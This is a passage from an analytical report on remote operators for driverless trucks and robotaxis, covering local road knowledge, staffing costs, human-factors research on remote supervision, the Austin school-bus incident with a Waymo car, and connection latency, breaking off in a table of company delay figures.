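An operator who knows the area might settle in two minutes a problem that would take a stranger six, and might make fewer mistakes. Suppose a truck from Dallas reaches the Houston depot at 2:30 a.m. and the main gate is shut. A local operator knows that the night staff use a back gate, down a side road that looks private. Anyone else has to phone the depot and may get no answer. The local operator may also know that a road crew closes the same lane every Tuesday night, that one underpass floods after heavy rain, and that the police in one county usually direct trucks along the shoulder while those in the next hold them back.

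Most of this local knowledge concerns the two ends of the trip. Interstates have the same signs and lane markings across the country, so a driver from Ohio can cross Texas without extra training, but practices differ from depot to depot. Operators may therefore need to know individual yards, and one who covers a quarter of a company's routes could still be unfamiliar with most of the yards.

Any estimate of how much time local knowledge saves is a guess. None of the seven companies that replied to Senator Markey compared operators who knew a road with operators who didn't. Aurora was the only truck company among them. According to its reply, Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, so it could check whether they get faster and more accurate during their first months of helping cars in a new city.

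### Controllers and harbour pilots

Air traffic controllers qualify for particular pieces of airspace. The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) requires managers of centres that handle aircraft between airports to divide their control rooms into "areas of specialization" where the airspace is complex enough to need it. Each area is a group of related sectors, and controllers must stay in practice on the sectors in their own area.

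*The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (National Academies, 2025) puts the average time to full certification at these centres at 4.3 years for fiscal year 2019, up from 3.1 in 2010. Controllers spend much of that time learning the job itself, so the figures for those who move are a better guide to how much place matters. Controllers who had certified at a smaller airport facility and then transferred to a busier one needed another 1.6 years on average in 2018, slightly longer than the 1.4 years they had taken to certify the first time. Even the 1.6 years overstates the effect of place, because the new facility was also harder.

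Local qualifications make staff hard to move. According to the FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, about 1,000 controllers who had certified elsewhere were training again after a move, compared with about 11,000 certified controllers at work. The National Academies found that only 18 percent of transfers out of overstaffed facilities between 2010 and 2024 went to understaffed ones. Controllers mostly choose their own transfers, so retraining only partly explains that low share. But a truck company with regional operators would have similar, though milder, difficulty moving staff whenever a customer moved its freight to another route.

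Harbour pilots are also licensed for particular waters, and they normally qualify only after many supervised trips through them. Much of what they need to know can't be seen from the ship, such as where the sandbanks lie and how the current changes with the tide. They use this knowledge while directing a vessel that may need a mile or more to stop.

Air traffic controllers and ship pilots need to memorise local knowledge because they may not have time to look anything up. A controller has several aircraft moving at once, and a pilot's ship is already in the channel. A remote assistant usually deals with one truck, which has often stopped, and the cameras show most of what matters. Some local knowledge would still help, because the cameras don't show whether a verge is too soft to hold a loaded trailer. A remote driver steering through a crowded yard can't stop to read, so they would need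 to memorise more.

### The cost of dividing the fleet

In the 200-truck example, a single pool of 10 operators keeps the chance of waiting below 1 percent. If the company instead splits the fleet into four regions of 50 trucks, each with its own operators, each region gets 10 requests an hour. At six minutes each, these requests keep an average of one operator busy. With four operators in a region, 2 percent of requests have to wait. A fifth operator cuts this to 0.4 percent, so meeting the same standard takes 20 operators in all.

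The amount of work hasn't changed, but an idle Houston operator can no longer help a truck near Dallas. The company needs more seats as it divides the fleet into smaller areas. With ten areas of 20 trucks, each area would need three seats, or 30 in total.

Faster answers could offset some of the loss. If local knowledge cut the average request from 6 minutes to 4.8, four seats per region would be enough, for a total of 16. Reducing the total to 12 would require an average of just under 2.6 minutes. The regional scheme would need fewer seats than the single pool only if each region could manage with two, which would require an average of no more than about 53 seconds. Local knowledge might make a request about a locked gate that short, but it won't for a crash scene, where operators spend most of the time working out what is happening.

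Regional operators would also get half as much practice at the job overall. The 200 trucks send about 6,700 requests a week, so 50 employees in a single pool handle about 134 each. Regional teams would need twenty seats and about 100 employees, who would handle about 67 each. Because the staff would double, each employee would deal with a given yard in their region twice as often as in the single pool, rather than four times as often.

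Dividing operators by region lengthens waits even more when many trucks need help at once. If an accident stops 20 trucks in one region and its five operators are all free, the last truck waits 18 minutes for help, while 15 operators elsewhere may have little to do. If all the operators were in a single pool and ten were free, the last truck would wait six minutes.

Regional operators are still affordable. At $40 an hour per seat, the extra ten seats add 3.6 cents per truck-mile, which is little compared with a driver's pay. Spread over 40 requests an hour, they cost $10 per request. If sending a crew to a stuck truck costs $500, regional operators would pay for themselves once their knowledge avoided one such trip in every 50 requests, or fewer trips if it also prevented crashes. A company could test whether this happens by running a trial in one region.

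Larger fleets lose less efficiency when they divide their operators by region. With 2,000 trucks, a single pool needs 57 seats, while four regions of 500 trucks need 76 in total, an increase of a third. A company could therefore start with one pool and divide it later, once each region has enough work to keep a fair number of operators busy.

### Does it matter where the operator sits?

The public argument about remote operators, which concerns Waymo's robotaxis, tends to confuse where operators sit with how well they know the place where the vehicle drives. At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some of its remote agents work in the Philippines. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026), Senator Markey called this a safety issue and mentioned delayed information,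 cybersecurity and unfamiliarity with American roads. Delays and cybersecurity depend on where the agent sits and how the network is built, while familiarity with the roads depends on what the agent knows.

About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines. *Advice, not control* (2026), a public statement Waymo issued after the hearing, states that all agents must have driving licences, but not from which country. In its letter to Markey of the same date, Waymo says the overseas agents hold Philippine licences. Waymo also requires good English, retrains all its agents every six months and says that those overseas "are trained on local road rules", presumably meaning the rules where the cars drive.

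That didn't satisfy Markey. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' replies, argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing an American test, because "the rules of the road will almost certainly vary by location". Of the seven companies, only Waymo has a large share of agents without a US licence. (Motional, another robotaxi developer, makes an exception for a few people who can't get one because of a physical disability.)

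But rules also vary between American states. Aurora has remote specialists in Pittsburgh, and a Pennsylvania licence doesn't prove that its holder knows the traffic law of Texas, where Aurora's trucks run. Waymo's US agents work in Arizona and Michigan, so a car stuck in San Francisco has no local agent even when one of them answers. A US licence does show that its holder has encountered the features American roads share, which a newcomer might get wrong, but it is weak evidence of knowing a particular place.

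One of those shared features is the rule that traffic must stop for a school bus with its stop sign out, which many countries don't have. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed such a bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The office asks whether the agent had a US licence, but doesn't answer the question. Better training or a licence requirement might have helped if the agent didn't know the rule, but would have made little difference if the agent didn't see the sign on the screen.

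Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. By that standard, Waymo's best reply would be to publish the error rates of its overseas and American agents on the same kinds of request. Markey's side still has a reasonable point about licences, because a government sets the driving test, whereas Waymo designs its own training. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, partly addressed this concern in 2025 by auditing Waymo's remote assistance, including its training. Requiring every operator, wherever they live, to pass a test on the rules of each state served would address the problem more directly than a US licence does.

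The Trucker reports that Bot Auto promised to use only staff based in the United States so that operators would speak fluent English, know American traffic law and emergency procedures, and have a reliable connection with the police and firefighters who call. These are sensible priorities for a job that consists largely of talking to officers at the roadside, but an operator in Ohio could meet them all without ever having seen a Texas highway. Bot Auto's ride-alongs and training sessions with emergency services in Texas probably build more local knowledge than the promise does.

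Other companies hire for local knowledge or teach it. Tesla looks for operators who already know local driving law, but the centre that backs up its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, is in Palo Alto, California. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, gives its operators more training when its service area grows. May Mobility runs all its remote assistance from Ann Arbor, Michigan.

### Local knowledge without regional teams

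The cheapest compromise is to write local knowledge down. When a truck at the Houston depot requests help, the operator's screen could show a note that the night staff use the back gate, with a photograph and a phone number. If reading the notes added 30 seconds to every request, the 200-truck fleet would need 11 seats instead of 10. Notes suit yards and regular roadworks, where the same facts come up repeatedly. But they go out of date, and a wrong note could be worse than none because the operator may trust it. Each note therefore needs a date and someone responsible for checking it, perhaps a member of the terminal staff who works at the gate.

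A general pool could also pass its hardest requests to local specialists. If nine requests in ten take 5 minutes and the tenth takes 15, the average stays at six minutes. Nine general operators and one specialist for each of the four regions could then handle the work, for a total of 13 seats. The specialist would be busy for about a fifth of the hard requests, which would go to a general operator instead. The specialists would still be idle for most of the shift, and this estimate leaves out the time needed to recognise a hard request and hand it over.

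Better still, every operator could belong to the general pool and also know some places well. If each of the ten operators on duty learned two of the four regions, every region could have five people who knew it. The system would offer each request to one of them first, and to anyone else if all five were busy, which would happen to roughly a few requests in a hundred. The company would need no extra seats, but it would have to train everyone on two regions and plan each shift so that every region was covered.

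| Arrangement for 200 trucks | Seats | Cost per truck-mile |
|---|---|---|
| One pool, each operator knows two regions | 10 | 3.6 cents |
| One pool with local notes | 11 | 4.0 cents |
| General pool and four local specialists | 13 | 4.7 cents |
| Four separate regions | 20 | 7.3 cents |
| Ten separate areas | 30 | 10.9 cents |

The costs cover seats only, not the extra training or the work of keeping notes up to date.

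Waymo specialises by type of problem. Its agents must pass a test for each kind of request before handling it, and its system sends requests only to agents with the right certificate. Its most senior agents, all in the United States, form the team that responds to collisions. A truck company could likewise train separate operators for roadworks, yards and breakdowns. This also divides the pool of operators, but it does less harm than dividing them by region if senior staff can take easy requests when they are free.

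However, the mix of problems can change quickly. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6 percent by early 2026, because its software had become better at getting round them. Operators who specialised in obstacles would have had to learn to handle other problems. Local knowledge, such as where a site's back gate is, can also lose its value once the truck's own map includes it.

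Using centres in distant time zones makes it harder to keep local teams. Trucks run all night, and two in the morning in Dallas is mid-afternoon in the Philippines, so an operator there could help a truck in Texas during ordinary working hours. Aurora's two centres are only an hour apart, so neither can cover the other's nights during its own daytime. A company that handed the whole fleet from one distant centre to another could keep a single pool of operators on duty at every hour, but most of them would never have seen the roads, so the company would depend heavily on training and notes.

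## How well do people supervise and drive from a distance?

A remote operator who has never seen a road has to work out what is happening there from a screen. This is probably manageable if the truck has already stopped on a wide shoulder, where taking half a minute to look around does little harm. Intervening while a truck is moving at 65 mph is much harder, because people often need more time to understand a traffic scene than they have at that speed. Operators also make mistakes, and at least one driverless car has broken the law by following a remote assistant's wrong answer. Much of the evidence comes from cars, drones and small ground robots, because few researchers have studied people who oversee or drive trucks remotely.

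### What the cameras leave out

Drivers need to see what is around them, understand what it means and anticipate what will happen next. Psychologists call this situation awareness. At a crash site, for example, an operator has to spot the police officer, realise that the officer's raised hand applies only to the next lane, and expect the car ahead to pull out.

A driver builds up this awareness throughout the trip, but a remote operator has to start from nothing, as Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) point out in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*. A driver who reaches the crash has seen brake lights for half a mile and knows that the van behind keeps trying to overtake. An operator who joins when the truck stops knows none of this. A replay of the last few seconds might help, and one software company already offers operators recordings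 from before the request, but the scene keeps changing while the operator watches.

The operator also gets less information from the scene. A forward camera gives a poorer sense of depth than a driver's own view, partly because it weakens the effect that makes nearby objects seem to move faster than distant ones. Any sound is lower in quality and competes with control-room noise. The operator can't feel the truck accelerate or sway, which makes speed harder to judge. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) adds that remote drivers can't feel the slope of the road or the weight of the load, and may not hear an engine starting to fail. Some remote operators have told journalists that the work feels like a game, which is worrying if the operator is steering a loaded truck.

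Cameras and sensors have advantages too. Cameras can show the operator all sides of the truck at once, and lidar works in the dark. An operator might notice a cyclist beside the trailer whom a driver would have missed. But every extra display takes attention, and controls that improve the view can cause new mistakes. Mutzenich and colleagues describe an operator at a 2002 robot rescue competition who turned his robot's camera to the left for a closer look and forgot to turn it back. He thought the camera was pointing straight ahead and drove the robot into the crowd.

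### How long before an operator can act safely?

Mutzenich and colleagues collect several experiments on how long people take to understand a scene or take control. The last column of the table shows how far a truck going 65 mph travels in that time.

| What people had to do | Time | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Take back control of a car they were sitting in | About 3 seconds | 90 m |
| The same, after playing on a tablet | 5–8 seconds | 145–230 m |
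| Become aware of a hidden or developing hazard | About 8 seconds | 230 m |
| Feel safe enough to take over in a simulated scene | About 12 seconds | 350 m |
| Reproduce the positions of traffic from a video of a three-lane road | 7–20 seconds | 200–580 m |
| Judge the speeds of the other cars in the video | 20 seconds or more | 580 m or more |
| Understand why a remote vehicle needs help, if it gives the reason | About 29 seconds | 840 m |
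| The same, if it cannot give the reason | About 162 seconds | 4,700 m |

The shortest times are the least relevant to remote operators, because those drivers were already in the car and probably had some idea of the traffic around them. The times also measure how soon people took control, not how well they then drove. A driver can take hold of the steering wheel sooner than they can find out whether the next lane is clear.

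If a truck detects something dark in its lane 300 metres ahead and slows gently, an operator has about ten seconds before the truck must brake firmly. That may be long enough to recognise a strip of tyre, but it is probably too short to judge how fast cars in the next lane are approaching, which the operator would need to know before steering around the object. So if the truck needs help while moving, the operator should assess the object and the truck's software should handle the lane change.

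The last two rows come from field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain, so the exact times may not apply to highway trucks. But operators took more than five times as long when the vehicle could not report what had gone wrong. Part of the difference may be because problems that software cannot identify are also harder for people. Even so, a truck should send whatever information it has about the problem, such as "lane markings do not match the map", even if that information is uncertain.

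People can answer much faster when the question is simple. They can grasp the gist of a picture within a fraction of a second, so an assistant may need only a moment to recognise an empty bag. This fits Waymo's claim that most of its remote interactions last seconds. But an operator who answers one question quickly may still know little about the rest of the scene, and would need more time before starting to drive.

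### Driving a truck from a desk

*Exploration into the Needs and Requirements of the Remote Driver* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the best account of what remote truck drivers miss. It reports interviews with six people who had used a remote driving workstation in a British trial of a 40-tonne automated electric truck. The truck carried goods between a warehouse run by the logistics company Vantec and Nissan's car factory in north-east England. When the automated driving system could not cope, it stopped the truck, and a remote driver could take over at the workstation, which had three screens.

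The drivers liked the system, and some said it worked better than they had expected. Their main complaints were that flat screens made it hard to judge distances, speed and the size of the truck, especially on narrow roads, and that they could not feel acceleration or bumps in the road. One interviewee had noticed that remote drivers could not always feel the difference between a light trailer and a heavy one. The trailer's weight affects how early they need to brake on a slope or in a wet yard.

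One remote driver said they lost sight of the trailer's rear during a tight reverse. A driver in the cab can look round to see where the trailer is going. Articulated trucks are already hard to reverse, because the driver must first steer the opposite way from where the trailer should go, then correct before it turns too far. A remote driver who can't see the trailer's back corners may notice too late that one of them is about to hit a post.

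The interviewees suggested wide-angle mirrors, on-screen markers showing the truck's position, and virtual-reality headsets. Headsets can cause motion sickness, because the wearer sees movement that the body does not feel. A camera on the back of the trailer would address the reversing problem more directly than these aids, but trucking companies often swap trailers, and the next trailer might not have a camera. Cameras fixed around the loading bay would work with any trailer.

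Adding a seat that moves with the truck costs more, and the evidence for it is weak. Linkov and Vanžura cite a study in which drivers of cars with more physical feedback seemed to have better situation awareness, but the difference was not statistically significant. A simple display of the trailer's weight might provide some of the same information for far less money.

Interviews also can't show how well people drive. Li and colleagues did not measure performance, and a safety driver sat in the truck throughout the trial. The remote drivers said that their decisions to go or stop matched the safety driver's, but Linkov and Vanžura report that people's ratings of their own situation awareness do not correlate with objective tests. In one such test, the experimenter pauses a simulation and asks, for example, where the other vehicles are. Operators who feel confident but understand little of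 the situation are especially dangerous, and interviews would probably not identify them.

To compare remote driving with driving from the cab, researchers would need the same truck drivers to complete the same manoeuvres in both settings. They could count the posts hit while reversing and time each attempt. Li and colleagues call for similar comparisons of how quickly and how well remote and on-board drivers take over.

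Tests with small military ground vehicles suggest how demanding remote driving can be. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), operators sent a vehicle along a border fence at 7 km/h. When one person drove and another watched the fence, the pair took an average of four seconds to identify an obstacle in the vehicle's path and missed 3 percent of obstacles. One person doing both jobs took an average of seven seconds and missed 6 percent, and also took three times as long to identify dangers on the fence.

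Only three operators took part in the one-person test, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, their task was similar to that of a remote driver reversing a trailer through a busy yard, who must steer while watching for people. A second operator, or an employee standing in the yard, could watch while the driver steers. But the pairs in the fence test were sometimes slow to stop because the observer first had to tell the driver about the danger. An emergency stop button for the observer would avoid most of that delay.

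Kodiak limits remote driving to low speeds, but this solves only part of the problem. A truck moving at walking pace can stop within a few metres. But yards are where a driver most needs a sense of depth and a clear view behind the truck, which the cameras in the British trial did not fully provide.

### Fifteen aircraft or three

The military drone studies in the same paper offer some of the most detailed evidence on how many vehicles one person can handle. Porat and colleagues found that one experienced operator could monitor up to 15 drones but control no more than three. Monitoring those 15 drones was a different and much narrower job than the one in the earlier staffing example of 20 trucks per seat, although the numbers are close.

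The five operators in the monitoring study checked whether each drone was working properly by reading measurements of things like the engine and the communication link. They did not have to watch what was happening on the ground. At first they compared the readings with a paper checklist. With five drones, this took five minutes per drone, and the operators said they could not imagine adding a sixth.

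Better displays helped operators supervise more drones. When the system marked abnormal readings and showed all the drones at once, operators noticed most faults within about five seconds and could supervise ten drones as well as five. A later version replaced each drone's readings with one icon on a map and added an alert for any drone that left its route. With it, operators managed 15 to 17 drones. In an earlier test with slightly more detailed icons, they had felt they were losing control once the seventeenth drone joined.

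But noticing a fault is easier than finding its cause. When the researchers added graphs to help operators trace faults, finding the cause took under five minutes in most cases, down from an average of 13. The operators could then handle only ten drones, because they spent more time investigating. A truck company that expects its monitors to diagnose faults should therefore assign them fewer trucks than it assigns to monitors who only pass alerts to a colleague.

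The control study was much harder. Ten operators each used three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. The drones largely flew themselves, so the operators' job was to direct the cameras and interpret three video feeds. Each scenario lasted only four minutes, but seven of the ten operators gave up before the end. In a later study with additional software tools, single operators could handle three drones watching a building, although they missed more vehicles than teams of three. With four drones, some operators ignored one of the video feeds.

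For trucks, the limit of three applies best to the number of difficult situations an operator handles at once. One operator may be able to serve more than three trucks, since most need no help at any given moment. But giving an operator three open cases at once would be unwise, even if each seemed simple. The safest rule for a control centre is probably one case per operator at a time.

Watching video from several moving vehicles falls somewhere between these two jobs. In another fence test, one person watching the cameras of five ground vehicles missed 4 percent of obstacles, barely more than the two-person team did with one vehicle. An operator who performed just as well with a truck at 65 mph would still be too late. The operators took about five seconds to identify an obstacle. A vehicle moving at 7 km/h covers 10 metres in that time, but a truck at 65 mph covers 145 metres, roughly the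 distance it needs for a firm stop.

The participants were also experienced soldiers in a simulated control room or on a controlled route, with nobody changing lanes around them. Trucks have to deal with other drivers, many of whom are unpredictable.

### Watching when almost nothing happens

Attention also fades during long stretches without trouble. The two-person fence test had about a hundred events in an hour, which gave operators little time to get bored, but a person watching trucks on an interstate at night might see nothing unusual for hours. Better software makes this worse by leaving even less to notice, and it may also lead operators to trust the truck too much.

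The problem is smaller for operators who only answer requests. In the 200-truck example, each of the ten operators gets a request about every 15 minutes and only has to notice an alarm between requests.

The remote drivers in the British trial said they kept watching the cameras even when the truck was driving itself. Li and colleagues think this may partly reflect the novelty of the system, and warn that such undemanding work can cause fatigue and inattention. A short trial with a few enthusiastic drivers is a poor guide to how closely employees will watch after months of night shifts.

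Researchers at North Carolina State University propose giving remote operators more information from the vehicle and having them watch it more closely, so that they can anticipate trouble. In most current systems, operators intervene only after the vehicle prompts them, according to NC State's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers*. Jing Feng, a psychologist who worked on the proposal, expects the change to improve operators' situation awareness and lead to faster responses and fewer bad decisions.

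On the highway, a proactive operator might notice brake lights ahead and a van drifting towards the truck's lane. If the truck then requested help, the operator would already understand the scene, which could save many of the seconds that someone who hadn't been watching would need.

Nobody has yet tested the proposal as a whole. It draws on research into alertness and on studies of people driving ordinary and partly automated cars. The next step is to try it in simulations or under controlled conditions. Some separate evidence supports keeping operators involved. Linkov and Vanžura cite a study in which situation awareness improved when the car's system began communicating with an operator after a long period of inactivity. Such a message might be as simple as a truck announcing that it will reach a work zone in five minutes.

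The main drawback is the number of operators needed. Feng says research shows that people can monitor two vehicles very well but perform significantly worse with four. NC State does not give the size of the decline. If two is the practical limit for close monitoring, operators would cost about 36 cents per truck-mile, ten times as much as if each monitored 20 trucks. That would still cost less than a driver in each cab, but each operator would oversee only two trucks rather than a large fleet.

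A sensible compromise would be to monitor trucks closely only on difficult segments, much as Rudin and colleagues suggest. This would also make the supervisor's shift less monotonous.

Companies also have to decide which trucks to assign to the same operator. Feng warns against giving one person two vehicles that are close together, because an erratic third vehicle could endanger both at once. Two trucks a few seconds apart on an interstate could easily meet the same swerving car, and their operator could respond for only one of them in time.

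Porat and colleagues, however, found that when the areas two drones were watching overlapped, one operator could do better than a team, because the team had to coordinate and often reported the same vehicle twice. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of work. If two trucks have stopped at the same closed lane, one operator should handle both, since that person has to understand the scene only once. If the trucks are moving and need close monitoring, it is safer to give them to different people.

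### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a remote assistant's wrong answer led an empty Waymo car to pass a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, has published a preliminary account. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the following sequence:

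1. The bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.
2. The Waymo car, travelling east on the same undivided road, stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three other cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
4. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car passed the bus, this time going east.
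6. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

There was no crash. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, so human drivers on the spot did no better than the remote assistant. But the Waymo car had already correctly stopped, and would probably have stayed there if the assistant had answered correctly.

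The assistant was not in the Philippines, where Waymo's agents without a US driving licence work, so the lack of a licence is less likely to have caused the error. Senator Markey's office also asked whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. A delay of a fraction of a second seems unlikely to explain the error, because the stop arms were still out when the car moved off.

The NTSB has not explained the mistake. The assistant may have had a poor view of the signals, or seen an image captured between flashes. The assistant could also have thought it was safe to go after seeing other cars pass the bus.

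Waymo's software had trouble with school buses even without bad advice. In December 2025 the company filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus, or were stopping for one, and then drove on before it switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo had already updated the software in all the affected cars before the January incident.

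The NTSB inquiry was still open in September 2026. It covers several incidents in Austin, including one two days later with a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that investigators have also looked into an incident on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

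NHTSA has started to examine whether the recall worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency opened a query into 2,895 Waymo cars on 9 November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after the company said its update was complete. Austin's school district has recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. It isn't clear how many of the violations involved a remote assistant.

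### Does the software reject unsafe advice?

All seven companies that replied to Senator Edward J. Markey, including Aurora, said that their systems would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. His office rightly argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this, although some companies made stronger claims than others. Zoox said that its robotaxi would not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said only that its system "can also reject" suggestions, which could be true even if it failed to do so in one case.

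The claim is most plausible when the car can check the advice itself, as when its sensors detect a pedestrian on a path that an assistant has approved. In Austin, the car requested help because it was uncertain about the bus's signals, so it could not easily detect the assistant's error.

Risk remains even with careful staff, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the software estimates a 90 percent chance that the bus's signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 99 percent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the signals are active in 900, and assistants wrongly answer "no" in nine of them. They correctly answer "no" in 99 of the other 100 cases. Nine of the 108 cars that get a "no", or one in 12, would therefore be wrong to go.

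If the system sent every "no" to a second, equally accurate assistant, the risk would fall to about one in 1,100, provided the two people made their mistakes independently. If both see the same blurred picture, the second answer reduces the risk much less. Waiting for a clearer view may be a better check, and the wait should be short because the bus will soon fold in its stop arms and leave.

Staying put by mistake delays the car for perhaps a minute, while driving on by mistake could kill a child. The software should therefore require stronger evidence to drive on than to stay put. But always staying put would also be unsafe, because a stopped car can block an ambulance.

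Aurora says that its trucks act on a remote assistant's suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. That should protect against an assistant who proposes a path through a barrier. It offers less protection if the truck asks the assistant to identify a dark object in its lane and the assistant mistakes a piece of steel for a strip of tyre. The truck's software may then accept that answer and classify a path over the object as safe.

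When a remote person steers, the software may have even less opportunity to catch an error. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. A speed limit makes most mistakes less harmful but doesn't prevent them, and a loaded truck can crush someone at walking pace. Kodiak's software limits what the remote driver can do, which adds a useful safeguard if the truck's sensors can detect the person or object in danger. The rear of the trailer, where the remote drivers in Britain lost their view, would be a good place to test this safeguard.

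Companies could test whether their software rejects bad advice by giving it deliberately wrong advice in simulation and publishing the share it rejects. The tests could include wrong answers to questions the software cannot settle alone, because a high rejection rate for impossible paths would show little about how a truck responds when it requests help and a person wrongly answers "no".

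## What happens when the connection is slow or fails?

A remote driver sees the road a fraction of a second late, and the vehicle then takes time to respond to the steering wheel. In a 2026 test on a research car, the two delays added up to about half a second. A truck at 65 mph travels 14.5 metres in that time. This delay is too long for steering a truck on an interstate, but it hardly matters when an operator is advising a truck that has already stopped. A complete loss of connection can last minutes and causes trouble for both steering and advising.

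### Where half a second goes

Latency is the delay between an event at the truck and its appearance on the operator's screen, or between a command and its effect. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) measured both delays on a parked car in Luxembourg over commercial 4G and 5G networks. Motion sensors recorded when the remote steering wheel began to turn and when the one in the car followed. The car's steering wheel then triggered a light in front of the camera, and a sensor on the operator's screen detected when the light appeared there. The table shows the average delays over 5G.

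| Part of the loop | Delay |
|---|---|
| Camera captures the picture | About 120 ms (estimate) |
| Car's computer prepares the video | 39 ms |
| Network carries the video | 15 ms |
| Operator's computer processes it | 11 ms |
| Screen displays it | 8 ms |
| Remote steering wheel reports its position | 5 ms |
| Computers at both ends process the command | 20 ms |
| Network carries the command | 10 ms |
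| Car turns its own steering wheel | About 270 ms (estimate) |
| Total | About 500 ms |

The network accounts for only about 25 of the 500 milliseconds of total delay, so a faster network would have helped little. The median total was 516 milliseconds over 4G and 498 over 5G. A better camera and a quicker steering motor would save more time. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) also warns that network delay alone does not show how well a remote driving system performs, because the camera's frame rate and the video compression can add a lot of delay.

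The researchers got the camera and steering figures by subtracting everything they could measure from the total. The network could be much slower for a moving truck far from a mast. A truck's air brakes also take a moment to respond, whether the driver is remote or in the cab.

These figures exclude human reaction time. The table below allows one second for it, which is reasonable for someone already driving but too short for an operator who has just joined.

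| | At 10 mph | At 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in 300 ms | 1.3 m | 8.7 m |
| Distance covered in 500 ms | 2.2 m | 14.5 m |
| Distance covered in 500 ms plus one second to react | 6.7 m | 44 m |
| The same, plus firm braking to a stop | 10 m | 184 m |

The delay lengthens a stop from 65 mph by only about 9 percent, but it affects steering far more. An interstate lane is usually 12 feet wide and a truck 8.5 feet, which leaves about half a metre on each side. At 65 mph, a truck pointing two degrees away from the direction of its lane drifts sideways at a metre per second, so it uses up that half-metre in the half second the signals take to make the round trip. At 10 mph it would drift only 8 centimetres in that time. Delay can also make drivers overcorrect, because they turn the wheel further when the truck doesn't seem to respond.

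This is why remote driving makes sense in a yard and not on a highway. In an earlier test with the same research car, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found an average video delay of 202 milliseconds and concluded that remote driving with that delay was safe below 20 km/h (12 mph). Tesla's limit for its remote staff is similar, at 10 mph.

### The 300-millisecond limit

People who write about remote driving often treat a delay of 300 milliseconds as the point where it becomes dangerous, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey does in its report on remote assistance. The figure comes from a simulator experiment that Stefan Neumeier and colleagues published in 2019. Twenty-eight people drove with no added delay, with 150 milliseconds and with 300. They parked, followed a winding road and completed a pylon course that needed a lot of steering. They also drove a fourth, longer route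 on which the delay varied.

Neumeier (2023), in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*, reports that drivers on a pylon course left their lane significantly more often with a 300-millisecond delay than with less delay. He thinks even 150 milliseconds might be too much on that course, though it made little difference on a winding road. Drivers also found the work harder as the delay grew, and the median workload score rose from 4.5 to 7.5 and then to 13. Neumeier concludes that a round-trip delay below 300 milliseconds is good enough for skilled and trained remote drivers.

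That is a much weaker claim than a safety limit. The experiment tested no delay between 150 and 300 milliseconds and none above 300, so it could not have identified a threshold. Neumeier describes the results as first tendencies because there were few participants and scenarios. The parking test, which matters most for trucks in yards, showed no significant differences, but it was poorly suited to detecting them because it left out lane keeping and drivers turned the wheel as far as it would go whatever the delay. Backing a trailer up to a loading bay might well have given a different result.

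Other limits on delay also have odd origins. Provost and colleagues cite a review of remotely operated robots for a maximum of 170 milliseconds, and a 2002 study of multiplayer computer games for the claim that delays become unacceptable after 500 milliseconds.

In *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), 25 people in a simulator drove past obstacles such as roadworks and pedestrians, with 100 or 300 milliseconds of added delay and two levels of video quality. The equipment already had a delay of 413 milliseconds, so the total was roughly 500 or 700 milliseconds. More delay and poorer video each made the work more demanding, but driving got only modestly worse. With 300 milliseconds added and the better video, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the speed in the best conditions.

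This could mean that people cope with far more than 300 milliseconds of delay. It could also mean that they fail to slow down when they should, since a driver who sees everything later needs more room at the same speed. Neumeier developed an algorithm that suggests a lower speed as the delay increases, and a truck could enforce that speed.

The test also shows that the figure of 300 milliseconds is ambiguous. It may mean the total delay or only the delay researchers added to a simulator that already had some, and few people who quote it specify which.

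### What the companies told Senator Markey

The companies that replied to Markey gave one-way delays, whereas Neumeier's 300 milliseconds is a round-trip delay. Doubling the companies' figures makes them roughly comparable.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Approximate round trip | Worst case, one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 200–280 ms | 500 ms |
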